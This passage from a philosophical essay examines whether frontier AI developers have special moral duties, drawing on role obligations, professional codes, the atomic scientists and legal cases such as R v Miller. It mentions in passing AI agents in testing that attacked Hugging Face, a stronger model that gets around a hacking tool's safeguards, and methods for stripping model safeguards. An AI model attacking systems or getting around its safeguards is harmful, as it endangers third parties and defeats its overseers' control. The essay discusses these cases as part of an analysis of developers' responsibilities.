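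A commitment creates some obligation even if its maker can revise it. A restaurant may change its opening hours next month, but it shouldn't close at noon while its sign says two. A developer likewise owes it to the public to follow its current framework and to give honest notice when the framework changes. This is a special obligation, though a modest one, and a company can keep it small by promising little. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe safe AI was possible has a similar limit, because Anthropic itself judges whether safe AI is possible.

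### What the position lacks

On Hardimon's account, a role's function determines what its occupant must do, so a role without a settled function has no settled duties. Everyone agrees that a captain should bring the ship in safely, but people disagree about whether a frontier developer's function is to sell useful software, to make powerful AI safe, or to keep less scrupulous rivals from building it first. These purposes call for different conduct when a test gives a worrying result.

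The lack of a function also weakens a promising argument for reform from within. Collins argues in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* that people in organisations should use the fundamental demands of their roles to challenge the demands that others impose on them. A financial adviser whose bank wants her to push risky investments could object that advisers are supposed to serve their clients. A developer that feels competition is forcing it to hurry has no equally clear purpose to appeal to. It also doesn't occupy a role in Collins's sense, which is a job within an organisation that has lines of reporting and delegation, because the AI industry is not an organisation.

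Nobody appoints frontier developers either. Illinois requires them to register, but a company that files the statement and pays the fee need not show that it is competent or that its model is safe. New York is considering a second law with state-licensed audits and possible limits on computing power, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*. Even that law would not license developers themselves. Cane's minister holds authority that the public gave her, and Moreau's officer commands soldiers whom the army has told to obey. A developer has acquired its power mostly by raising money and training models. That power may well create duties, but they would not come from an office.

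The legal category also fails the test of whether a duty would pass to the next occupant. Under SB 53, someone counts as a frontier developer because they trained a model. Buying a finished frontier model and running it unchanged would not make a company a frontier developer, however dangerous the model was. A new captain, by contrast, is responsible for the ship even though she didn't build it.

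Frontier AI developers also have no recognised client. OpenAI's charter named humanity, but humanity can't hire a different developer, ask to see the accounts or agree to a change in the terms. Professional codes might supply part of what is missing, but they mainly address engineers and scientists rather than the companies that employ them.

Developers should be careful about wanting a better-defined role, or at least about using one as a defence, because a role can narrow what its occupant should consider as well as add duties. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, discusses Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety regulator in 2007. Inspectors found that the reactor at Chalk River lacked earthquake-safe backup power for its cooling pumps, and Keen kept it shut. Hospitals soon ran short of the isotopes it made for medical scans and cancer treatment. Keen put the risk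 of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerated. She held that her job allowed her to consider only nuclear safety, and that Parliament should weigh the need for isotopes against it. Parliament did so and restarted the reactor. Russell thinks Keen was right to refuse and that Parliament could properly overrule her.

Keen could set the isotopes aside because Parliament had the facts and could act within weeks. Legislators, however, have left frontier AI developers to set their own thresholds and do most of their own testing. If a developer doesn't weigh the danger, quite possibly nobody will. An AI company might say in the same spirit as Keen that its job is to build and that legislators should weigh the risks, but its position doesn't excuse it from taking ordinary care.

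### A lone builder and a harmless company

A programmer working alone might discover a much more efficient way to train models and, with a hundredth of the computing power that would bring her under the American laws, build one that can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. She might have no customers, have promised nothing and hold no recognised position. California's legislature anticipated something like this, finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. For now, the Act would not cover her. Yet she plainly must not post the model online, and she should guard it as carefully as OpenAI would have to. These duties can't come from a role, because she has none. They must come from something she shares with OpenAI, such as having made the model, or knowing what it can do and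 being able to stop it, or the duty of care that everyone has.

A company with $600 million in revenue might spend more than 10²⁶ operations on a general-purpose model that performs too poorly to help anyone make a weapon. The company must still publish a framework, register in New York and, from 2028, pay for an audit in Illinois. It also has a moral reason to comply. If every company could exempt itself by judging its own models harmless, the law would not cover those that judged wrongly, and a company that exempted itself would be taking advantage of the others' compliance. But if the company files its statement a month late, it deserves about as much blame as someone who files a tax return late, because it has broken a duty of its position without endangering anyone.

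A frontier developer with a dangerous model is in both situations at once, and its role makes some difference to how much it is to blame. Suppose it hides a serious incident that it must report within 72hours. It leaves people in danger, as the lone builder would if she kept quiet, and it also prevents an authority that was relying on its report from responding. This somewhat supports the claim that breaching a duty with a special ground is worse than an otherwise similar breach of a general duty. But it does so only where others rely on the developer, for things like testing, reporting and keeping to a published framework, and mainly in places whose governments have such arrangements. The farmer in Bolivia has no part in an arrangement between a company and the state of California, but her claim not to be killed by the company's model is as strong as any Californian's.

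## What scientists and engineers owe the public as professions

Scientists and engineers often claim to serve the public everywhere. If joining a profession creates a duty to everyone, AI developers who belong to one could have a special obligation even to the farmer in Bolivia. Some scientists have argued the opposite, that their role frees them from worries about consequences that other people have to bear.

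### Bridgman's case for freedom

After Hiroshima, many scientists felt that they had to make sure people used their discoveries well. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, argued in his 1947 essay "Scientists and Social Responsibility" that this would ruin science. He thought that understanding nature takes all of a person's ability, so anyone who attempts it "can dare to accept no handicaps". A scientist who had to guarantee good uses would, in his view, spend his life forecasting what others might do with his results and lobbying for laws to prevent misuse. He would do both badly, and his research would end. Bridgman also argued that nobody demands this of other workers, such as iron miners, who don't have to make sure that none of their ore ends up in an enemy's guns.

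Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, identifies a political argument behind these practical ones. If scientists have a moral obligation to control their discoveries, then society has a right to demand that they do so and to punish those who fail. Bridgman denied that society has this right. He thought that in a free society, people cannot claim someone's labour merely because that person is able to give it. Politicians already have the authority to decide which research to fund and which industries to regulate, and Bridgman wanted them to control atomic energy.

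J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the atomic bomb, accepted much of Bridgman's case in his lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), although its famous line that "the physicists have known sin" seems to put him on the other side. Bridgman told *Time* magazine that if anybody should feel guilty it was God, who put the facts there. Oppenheimer argued that no scientist can hope to foresee what his research will produce, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He did not object to scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work, but he thought that doing so had achieved very little and never would achieve much.

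Bridgman himself took consequences into account. During the war he measured how uranium and plutonium behaved under high pressure for the Manhattan Project, the programme that built the atomic bomb, and in 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which urged peace because of the hydrogen bomb. Jalloh sees no contradiction here, because a scientist may take up any cause he likes as a citizen, while being a scientist commits him only to understanding the world honestly. Similarly, a chess player who makes a weak move to teach a beginner something has a teacher's reason for the move, not a chess player's.

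One letter that Jalloh quotes is harder to reconcile with this account. Before the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, Bridgman worried that scientists might have only a weak argument for believing that the bomb would not make the ocean explode. The explosion itself, which would hardly matter to "a world of dead men", concerned him less than the possibility that the test would go safely and the public would then learn what a risk the scientists had taken. People might then turn against science and suppress it. But their anger would be justified only if the scientists had owed them more care, which Bridgman denied.

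### Why the role does not excuse

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas replies that a role normally adds to the duties a person already has. A new parent acquires duties to her child and keeps all her duties to other people. Scientists likewise take on duties to report data honestly, answer valid criticism, review one another's work and train their successors. Hardly anyone disputes these duties, but there is disagreement about whether they replace everyone's duty not to create unreasonable risks, either carelessly (negligence) or knowingly (recklessness).

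Some roles remove a duty. Douglas thinks that most people who learn of a past crime should report it, but that a defence lawyer who hears of one from her client need not. This exemption is acceptable only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crimes and relies on the lawyer to speak for the accused. If nobody else had that job, her silence would leave crimes hidden.

Douglas argues that scientists cannot claim a similar exemption, because knowledge does not matter more than everything else and no one else is looking out for the dangers. People already rank some things above knowledge. Parents, for example, would not hand over their children for experiments with toxic chemicals, even though controlled tests on people might be the only way to understand the chemicals fully. Researchers also make choices about methods and data that may not appear in the published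 report, and while the work is under way they are usually the only people who understand how it could go wrong. The bomb project's own physicists were the ones who thought to check, before the first test, whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

Society could appoint overseers to do this for them. But Douglas argues that a single review at the start would not be enough, because risks can appear at any stage. The overseers would have to follow each project throughout and have the authority to change it, which would leave scientists with almost no independence. Scientists therefore have to do it themselves or give up the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect.

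Bridgman could answer that this choice is too stark. Ethics boards already review experiments on people, and scientists still choose most of their own research. Douglas accepts that others can share the burden, but adds that scientists lose independence as they hand more of it over. Bridgman's own proposal also has a gap, because politicians who can regulate a known hazard such as atomic energy can't regulate one that only the research team has noticed.

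Douglas's argument applies even more strongly to AI companies than to a solitary physicist. Bridgman was defending people who try to understand the world, whereas a frontier developer also sells what it makes. If its tests show that a model could help novices build biological weapons and it releases the model without safeguards, it can't claim, as Oppenheimer did, that nobody can foresee where research will lead. It also chooses its own training methods and safety thresholds, and while it keeps that freedom, it cannot leave the dangers to legislators. If it would rather leave them to the state, it should accept inspectors who can see its work at every stage and halt that work.

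This does not show that scientists have a duty nobody else has. Douglas says that a scientist's duty differs only in degree from a driver's duty to take care. She also suggests that scientists must consider consequences because nobody else can, but Jalloh replies that being the only person who can help is not a role, much as in the case of the poisoned drink. Douglas has refuted the claim that scientists are exempt, but the duty they have is the general duty of care in a very demanding form.

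### Duties that belong to groups

Scientific bodies have since moved towards Douglas's position and in some ways beyond it. *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (Douglas, 2021) describes how they used to treat freedom and responsibility as opposed and now tie them together. They also expect scientists to benefit humanity, which goes beyond the ordinary duty to take care. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union holds that scientists' role in serving the public gives them both ethical duties and the right to do research freely. The International Science Council's *A contemporary perspective on the free and responsible practice of science* (2021) states that scientists must consider how others could misuse their findings, act to reduce hazardous uses and warn of the risks of emerging technologies.

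These statements are some evidence of a special obligation, because a profession that announces such duties invites the public to rely on it. But a council's statement binds its members less than a promise they made themselves, and it may not apply to AI companies. Most frontier AI development takes place in the private sector, and the council acknowledges that research there lacks internationally agreed standards.

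A researcher who did everything on the council's list would have little time for research. Politi (2024), in *The Collective Responsibilities of Science*, argues that such duties belong primarily to groups, which can divide the work. Everyone on a beach has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if they all dive in, they may get in one another's way and drown, so the lifeguard goes. A laboratory can likewise assign some of its members to consider how its work affects the public.

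If one person is responsible for a project's ethics, everyone else may stop thinking about it. Politi reports that laboratories often satisfy their funders by recruiting an ethicist to "look after the ethics part" of a project. He therefore borrows Stephanie Collins's idea of membership duties, under which those without the special job must check that whoever has it is doing it, and act if not. He also wants each laboratory to have a written policy that makes this possible for junior staff, who may otherwise lack the power to speak up.

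By this standard, an AI company's duty goes beyond employing a safety team. Other staff have to notice whether the team can do its work, and warnings have to reach people who can act on them. OpenAI fell short when one team knew about the agents' message board but the information did not reach the people handling a security incident.

Politi is mainly concerned with getting scientists to do good, partly because ethics committees and codes of conduct already exist to prevent harm. Those safeguards do much less to prevent harm in frontier AI, so his scheme may matter more there than in the laboratories he had in mind. The scheme is harder to apply to a whole field, which has no leader and no procedure for making decisions. Politi discusses the philosopher Janet Kourany, who compares the scientific community to a trade union. One researcher who refuses to do a dangerous kind of research changes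 little, but a community that refused together could stop it. To refuse together, the community would need an organisation and rules that its members accept.

### The codes of engineers and computing professionals

Engineers have such rules. The best known, that they must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", is the first canon of NSPE, the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. This rule is relatively recent. The American Society of Civil Engineers' first code, from 1914, dealt only with how engineers should treat clients and one another, according to ASCE (2007). In 1946 NSPE's board approved canons that a joint committee had prepared for several engineering societies, according to NSPE's *History of the Code of Ethics for Engineers*. These required engineers to have "due regard" for the public's life and health, as quoted by PDHengineer,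 a training company.

An engineer required to have due regard for safety can still decide that cost matters more in a particular case, but one required to hold safety paramount must put it first. The civil engineers adopted the stronger wording only in 1976. Members of the committee revising the code had complained that it did not mention the public welfare, which they thought was an engineer's primary concern (ASCE, 2011). Most engineering codes now treat protecting the public as the most fundamental obligation, and NSPE found that all but a few societies also address reporting concerns to the authorities.

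One argument is that engineers owe this duty as their part of a bargain. Most people can't judge whether a bridge is safe, so they have to trust engineers. The state lets the profession set many of its own standards and bars unlicensed people from some engineering work. In return, engineers put the public's safety ahead of their clients' wishes and their own fees. Scientists once had a looser bargain with government. Issues in Science and Technology's *Perspectives on Science's "Social Contract"* quotes the physicist Harvey Brooks, who described it in 1988 as social benefits in exchange for self-governance and funding without conditions. The magazine calls that contract defunct, because the American government has cut research funding and attached conditions to what remains.

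This bargain can add to scientists' duty of care to the public, but it can't be the whole basis for that duty, because then the government could release them from it by cutting their grants. Professions have also used self-government for their own benefit. In the 1970s, civil engineers had to drop canons from their original code because the Justice Department objected to codes that banned price competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected NSPE's argument that its own ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering would endanger the public.

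The philosopher Michael Davis offers a better explanation of why engineers need a code. He sees it as an agreement among engineers that lets each refuse to cut corners without losing out to a colleague who would. His main example is the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation, and seven astronauts died. As a manager, he could weigh their safety against the wishes of an important customer, but as an engineer he had to put safety first. He knew the same facts in either role, so the example supports the view that a profession can add to the duties its members would otherwise have.

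The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computing professionals, also makes the public good the primary consideration in its code, last revised in 2018. In some respects this code suits AI better than the engineers' does. Under it, members should take extraordinary care over the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. This provision fits frontier models well if Pachocki is right that nobody can fully describe their overall behaviour. Members must also report signs of danger, and may have to go outside their organisation if its leaders do nothing. But the ACM's most severe penalty is expulsion, which does not bar anyone from working in computing.

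### Whether AI developers form a profession

An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her licence and the right to approve another. Nobody needs a licence to train a frontier model, and no professional body could stop a person or a company from training one. AI researchers also have little protection if they refuse to take part. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger, but not an employee who simply declines to work on a model she thinks is dangerous. Davis's agreement works only if people can keep it without giving up too much, and a researcher who refuses may lose her job.

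The contrast with engineering is weaker than this suggests. Most American engineers have no licence either, because states generally exempt people who work for manufacturers, including many who design cars and aircraft. These engineers still share training and standards with licensed ones, and it would be odd to think they owe the public less than a licensed engineer who designs car parks. AI researchers also have some shared training and standards. They read the same papers and attend the same conferences, and many would recognise the ACM's code as a fair statement of their duties. But they form at most a weak profession, so the duties that come with it are vague.

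A bigger difficulty is that professional codes bind individuals, while companies decide what to train and release. A chief executive need not belong to any computing society. Frontier developers could form an association with its own code and the power to expel members, and any company that joined would take on the code's duties. Like the professionals Davis describes, it could refuse to cut corners because its rivals had agreed to refuse too. But the least careful developers would have the most reason to stay out, and expulsion would not stop a developer from training models.

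The bargain argument still has a little force against the companies. Legislators have left them much of the freedom that engineers and scientists received, and a company that uses it plausibly owes some care in return. However, the public never offered the companies this freedom in exchange for anything, and they have it largely because legislators were slow to act.

### The atomic scientists

A profession can accept a duty without licences or the power to expel members. Nuclear physicists did so, although most did only after they had built the weapon. In June 1945 seven scientists on the bomb project in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, urged the American government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning and to demonstrate it first in an uninhabited place. The Franck Report argued that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries,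 because they knew of a grave danger that most people had never heard of. A panel of four leading physicists, including Oppenheimer, then advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

After the war the scientists campaigned openly and helped to win civilian control of atomic energy in the United States in 1946. They also wanted international control but did not get it. The 1948 issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that printed Oppenheimer's lecture also reported that talks at the United Nations were deadlocked. The Soviet delegate insisted that a ban on atomic weapons take effect before any treaty on controls.

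Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its attempt to build a bomb. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, private meetings at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed how to limit nuclear weapons and check that governments kept to the limits. These meetings helped prepare the way for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground, and Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The scientists made the arms race somewhat safer, but the world's stock of warheads still grew to about 70,000 by the mid-1980s.

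Scientists can also refuse to work on a weapon before it exists. Barbour recalls in *Applied Science And Human Welfare* that eighteen leading German physicists, four of them Nobel laureates, announced in 1957 that they would not work on anything connected with nuclear weapons. West Germany never built any, but the physicists deserve only part of the credit because the country had already renounced making them in 1954. Still, they had some leverage because they could withhold their work. The Chicago scientists had far less, because by the summer of 1945 the government hardly needed their consent. Frontier AI developers are better placed to refuse than either group as long as they keep control of their models, since they can still decline to release a model after building it.

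In a farewell speech at Los Alamos, which the Los Alamos National Laboratory has reprinted, Oppenheimer explained why physicists felt so responsible. Scientists had played a large part in making atomic weapons as well as laying the foundations for them, and so were "closer to it than any other group". That reason does not depend on belonging to a profession, so it would apply equally to a lone programmer who built a dangerous model.

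## Duties that come from having created a danger

A lone programmer who builds a model that can guide a novice through making a deadly virus holds no office, belongs to no real profession and has promised nothing, but she has created a new danger. Perhaps that alone means she must do more about it than other people, just as someone who spills oil on a staircase must do more than a neighbour who notices it. Such a duty would suit AI developers well, because it would not depend on a recognised role and they would owe it to everyone their models endanger, including a farmer in Bolivia.

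### What courts already require

After drinking one night, a man named Miller returned to the house where he was squatting, lay down on a mattress, lit a cigarette and fell asleep. Miller told the police, in a statement Lord Diplock later quoted, that he woke to find the mattress on fire, had nothing to put it out with, and went to sleep in the next room. The house caught fire, and a court convicted him of arson. The House of Lords, then England's highest court, upheld the conviction in *Regina Respondent and Miller Appellant* (1983), which lawyers call *R v Miller*.

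Miller committed arson by walking away once he knew about the fire, not by falling asleep with a cigarette. Diplock saw no rational ground for exempting people from criminal liability when they fail to counteract "a danger that one has oneself created", as the Court of Appeal recounts in *Evans, R v* (2009). Miller only had to do what was in his power, and calling the fire brigade would have been enough. Another squatter who saw the burning mattress and went back to bed would have behaved badly but committed no crime. English law likewise does not require a fit adult to save a child drowning in shallow water if the adult has no prior responsibility for the child.

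An American rule applies the same idea to compensation. Someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise that harm, even if the conduct was innocent. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes influential summaries of the law, included the rule in a 2012 volume. *The Continued Neglect of Continuing Risk* (2025), Engstrom's review for Jotwell, gives the example of a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its dangers were known, and who must warn her once they are. The rule covers only harm characteristic of the conduct. If Bill takes Mike to a basketball game and Mike falls down the stairs, Bill has no duty under this rule, though Mike would not have been there without him.

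Cardi, Jenne and Villarreal (2025) found in *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* that courts in thirty-one American jurisdictions have adopted the rule. But courts often fail to mention it in cases it fits, possibly because many lawyers and judges have never heard of it. The rule is therefore good evidence that people who think carefully about negligence find the principle reasonable, but much weaker evidence that an AI developer would lose in court.

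### From the mattress to the model

An argument for extending this principle to AI developers needs three premises:

1. Whoever creates a serious danger to other people must bear more cost to remove it than a bystander would have to.
2. A developer that makes a model with a dangerous capability creates such a danger, at least if other people can get hold of the model or it can act outside the developer's control.
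3. The later acts of users, other companies or the model itself do not release the developer from the duty.
4. Therefore the developer must bear more cost to protect people from the model than a bystander with the same knowledge and control would have to.

### Why a maker owes more than a bystander

When a fire is easy to put out, everyone in the room ought morally to put it out. The extra duty of the person who started it becomes clear when putting it out requires a greater sacrifice. Suppose Miller could save the people upstairs only by burning his hands badly. Barry and Øverland (2011) argue in *How Much for the Child?* that a bystander generally has to make only a moderate sacrifice, even to save a child who is about to die in front of him. On that view, another squatter might be allowed to protect his hands, but it is hard to believe that Miller would be.

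In *Responding to Global Poverty*, Barry and Øverland distinguish duties that rest on being able to help from duties that rest on having contributed to the harm. The second kind falls under what is usually called the contribution principle. As Barry describes it in *Applying the contribution principle*, people are responsible for addressing severe deprivation insofar as they have helped to bring it about. Barry and Øverland justify this on the grounds that contributors "give rise to cost". The victim would have been fine if they had been absent, so she has a complaint against them that she does not have against a passer-by. In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability*, Barry (2019) compares someone who negligently knocks a person into a pool with someone who hears struggling and negligently fails to investigate. Both have done wrong, but the one who knocked her in must make much larger sacrifices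 to get her out.

The principle draws on an older distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most philosophers who reject consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter) think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A maker who leaves a danger in place falls somewhere between the two. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, a woman has put poison in a teapot that one man drinks from every afternoon, and he will die unless she warns him. The philosopher Nathan Hanna argues that she must warn him even if she could use the time to save five strangers from drowning. Someone who had merely learned of the poison should save the five. But if an unconscious man is lying across the only road to the teapot, she may not drive over him, even to save five people about to drink the poisoned tea.

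People who create a danger must sacrifice more of their own interests to protect others from it, but this duty doesn't permit them to sacrifice other people. A company that has released a dangerous AI model therefore cannot justify exposing people to a new risk from a more powerful model simply by citing its duty to protect them from the first.

Ingmar Persson finds something self-indulgent in the poisoner's special concern for her own victim. If what matters is that people's rights are respected, he asks, why should she care more about her own victim than about anyone else's? She seems to be keeping her hands clean. The victim's complaint against her is a fair answer when the question is how much she must give up for him. It is a less convincing reason to let five strangers drown, but a developer's duty does not depend on whether it justifies that.

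Miller's case also helps answer the objection that only a promise or contract can create extra duties. He had never agreed to put out fires, but that would be an absurd excuse for letting the house burn. Reductionists have a better reply. The lawyer Glanville Williams treated Miller's fire as one continuing act, from the cigarette to the blaze, which would make leaving the mattress part of burning down the house. On this view, Miller broke only the duty not to harm people, which everyone has. Diplock preferred the theory that Miller had a duty to act, because he thought it would be easier to explain to a jury if the judge called it a "responsibility" instead of a "duty", but he held that both theories led to the same result. The choice of theory makes no difference here either, because even if a maker's duty derives from the general one, only the maker has to bear such a burden to fulfil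 it.

But a more demanding duty does not necessarily bring heavier blame. Warren Quinn points out that an ordinary citizen needs a stronger justification than a police officer to enter your home, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how hard a right is to override. So the contribution principle supports the claim that makers must sacrifice more, but it does not show that a developer who ignores a warning is more culpable than a stranger with the same control who does the same.

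### Whether making a capability creates a danger

A model with a dangerous capability threatens people to the extent that someone can use or steal it, or that it can act on its own. A developer that trains such a model and locks it away has created a small danger and must guard the model. If it then sells access to millions of people, it has created a larger danger. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't always contain it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested.

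The basketball example helps show how far this duty extends. Somebody could use a chatbot to write a cruel letter that drives its recipient to violence, but that is hardly a characteristic risk of training a frontier model. Help with making biological weapons is different if the developer's own tests suggest the model could provide it, because the developer has then identified the harm in advance and may have built safeguards against it.

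Often nobody knows whether a model has a dangerous capability. Barry discusses a similar problem with poverty, where people who accept the contribution principle may not know whether they have contributed. Courts handle such uncertainty with rules about who must prove what and how strong the proof must be. For AI, it seems fair to expect the developer to investigate, because it has the model and outsiders mostly don't. A company that avoided testing so that it would have nothing to act on would be like Miller if he had smelled smoke and chosen not to look.

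### When somebody else does the harm

A model that can help design a virus will not hurt anyone until someone makes and releases the virus. If that person's act is free, deliberate and informed, English criminal law normally treats it as breaking the causal chain between the supplier of the means and the harm. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a drug supplier is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed, responsible adult chooses to inject the drug and dies.

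Two years later the Court of Appeal considered the case of Gemma Evans, who had obtained heroin for her 16-year-old half-sister, Carly. After Carly injected it, Evans recognised the signs of an overdose because paramedics had once saved her from one. But she and their mother feared getting into trouble, so they put Carly to bed instead of calling for help, and Carly died overnight. After *Kennedy*, supplying the heroin could not by itself make Evans guilty of manslaughter, but the court upheld her manslaughter conviction because she had failed to get help. It held that someone who has "created or contributed to" a situation that she knows, or ought to know, has become life-threatening must normally take reasonable steps to save the other person.

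A user's crime may likewise relieve a developer of some of the blame for an attack without relieving it of the duty to respond. If the company learns that someone is using its model to plan a massacre, it must act. Failing to act would be harder to excuse than Evans's failure was, because Carly chose to inject herself and the victims of a massacre have no choice. But the developer has a better excuse for not noticing the danger, since Evans could see her sister, while a developer has to find a few dangerous conversations among millions and may reasonably miss some.

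Supplying the means to do harm can also be wrong in itself. Barry argues that a country that sells arms to a dictatorship contributes to the terror that follows, because it knowingly supplies those means. A shop that sells a kitchen knife to a murderer has not knowingly done so if it had no reason to suspect him. A frontier developer falls between these cases. It usually cannot identify the bad customer in advance, but if its tests are worrying, it knows that some customers will try to do harm and could kill thousands if they succeed.

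In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) imagine someone who builds a hacking tool around an existing language model, with good safeguards to keep it from attacking the wrong systems. A user later swaps in a stronger model that gets around the safeguards. If the toolmaker could not reasonably have foreseen this, they argue, there is little basis for blaming it, though it is still among the causes of any resulting harm. That seems right about blame, but the toolmaker should warn its users once it hears of the problem.

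The excuse is weaker for a model developer whose customer removes the safeguards, because developers already know that people do this. It is stronger if the customer adds a capability that the original model lacked, for instance by training it further on secret laboratory data. The original developer is then closer to Bridgman's iron miner, who supplies a material that others turn into guns. In either case, the company that made the change has also created a danger and has a duty to deal with it, but this does not by itself reduce the original developer's duty.

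When a model does harm on its own, there may be no intervening agent. If the model lacks the capacity for responsibility, its conduct is more like the spread of Miller's fire than like Carly's choice to inject.

### Does unpredictability let the maker off?

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that makers of learning machines cannot be responsible for much of what those machines do. Responsibility requires control, and a product's instructions normally determine who has it. If you burn your house down with a candle, it is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. But a learning machine keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers that galloping saves its battery, then runs into a child. The parents did not choose the gallop, and the manufacturer could not predict it. He concludes that society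 must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

Matthias moves too quickly from the fact that nobody could predict a particular act to the conclusion that nobody is responsible for its results. A manufacturer that knows its robot will learn by trial and error around small children knows enough to limit the robot's speed. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising its dangers. The same reasoning applies to much of frontier AI. If nobody can fully describe how a model will behave, as Pachocki writes, its developer knows this and can test and contain the model accordingly.

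Other critics think Matthias has misplaced the problem. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, argue that it lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that it reduces to one of two older problems. The first is that so many people may contribute to an outcome that no individual seems responsible. The second is whether groups can be responsible as groups. Most philosophers who discuss the matter think companies can be. If they are right, OpenAI could be responsible for an outcome even if none of its engineers is.

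*Agents of Chaos* (2026) finds that when AI agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads among owners, users and designers in ways that are hard to sort out or enforce. This difficulty is partly a result of how developers build the agents. Developers can reduce it by making their agents' actions traceable. If they don't, they have little ground to complain that nobody can tell who was at fault.

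Even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame for some of the harm, the maker may still have duties. Miller was asleep when his cigarette set fire to the mattress, so he had neither knowledge nor control at that moment, but his duty began when he woke up. Similarly, a developer that could not have foreseen what its model did can still be responsible for letting it happen again.

### Many small contributors

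Frontier models depend on the work of thousands of people who never trained one. In 2017, researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If the contribution principle applies to OpenAI, it may seem to apply to these researchers too.

Researchers can share responsibility for a danger even if no single paper makes much difference to it. Barry imagines ten people who separately dump waste into a river and poison Sally downstream. Any five loads would have killed her, so none of the ten made a difference, but it would be ridiculous for all of them to escape responsibility. A polluter who knows that she makes no difference does have weaker reasons not to dump her waste. She might be allowed to dump it to save two other lives, but not to save herself a trip to the town dump. Even if she would otherwise lose her job, Barry thinks she would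 still owe Sally compensation.

The polluters know that waste is poisonous and have somewhere else to put it. The transformer's inventors were trying to improve machine translation and had little reason to expect a catastrophe. They may now owe the public honest warnings about dangers they understand unusually well, but little more. Imposing duties on the millions of people whose writing companies used as training data would be even stranger, since most of them did not know they were contributing to anything.

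A researcher who discovers an easy way to remove the safeguards from a widely used model is closer to the polluters. She knows what people could do with the method, and she can tell the developer privately and delay publication, as security researchors often do with software flaws. This is a small burden, so it is reasonable to demand it of her even if somebody else might publish the method next month.

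It seems fair for everyone who contributed to a harm to share the cost of remedying it. But when some polluters can't pay, Barry doubts that the others may pay only their own small share. Similarly, a developer whose rivals have gone bankrupt or refuse to help probably can't justify limiting its share of the cost of protection to its market share.

### What a maker has to do

The duty covers dangers that a maker ought to know about, so the maker first has to look for them. A developer has to keep testing a model after release and watch how people use it. How much testing and monitoring is enough depends on the danger, and a developer can do enough without reading every conversation.

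When monitoring finds a problem, a warning is often the easiest way to prevent harm. In one of Engstrom's examples, Mel lends his car to a neighbour, reasonably believing that it is safe. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish. Mel keeps quiet, and the next day the brakes fail and the neighbour is hurt. Mel did nothing wrong by lending the car, but he should have warned the neighbour. An AI company may need to take more care with its warning, because if it announces publicly that a model can help make a virus, would-be attackers also learn where to look. The company might first tell governments and other developers whose models have the same flaw, then tell the public once there is a fix.

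Repair and recall are unusually easy for a developer that runs its model on its own computers. A carmaker has to persuade owners to bring their cars in, whereas such a developer can change the safeguards for everyone at once or switch the model off. Switching it off may hurt customers who depend on it, so that isn't always the right response. Engstrom notes that a driver whose car stalls may sometimes reasonably stay put. But losing a month's revenue is a poor reason to leave a serious danger in place, because a maker must accept more than the moderate burden expected of a bystander.

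Some dangers remain even after the maker has tried to fix them, and the maker should then help other people protect themselves. In cybersecurity, for example, Happe and colleagues describe how AI-written reports of supposed security flaws overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain cURL, a networking tool that billions of devices use. Only about 5 percent of reports in 2025 were valid, down from a usual 15 percent, and in early 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reports. The companies whose models made such reports easy to write left the volunteers to read them. Better models can also help defenders. Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its Firefox browser and made 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of about 21 a month the year before. Giving defenders early access to such models and paying for the work that follows is a sensible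 part of a maker's duty.

If these measures don't reduce the danger enough, the maker has to stop adding to it. For an AI company, this could mean withdrawing a model, or not training a stronger one until it can control the one it has.

### Weights that nobody can recall

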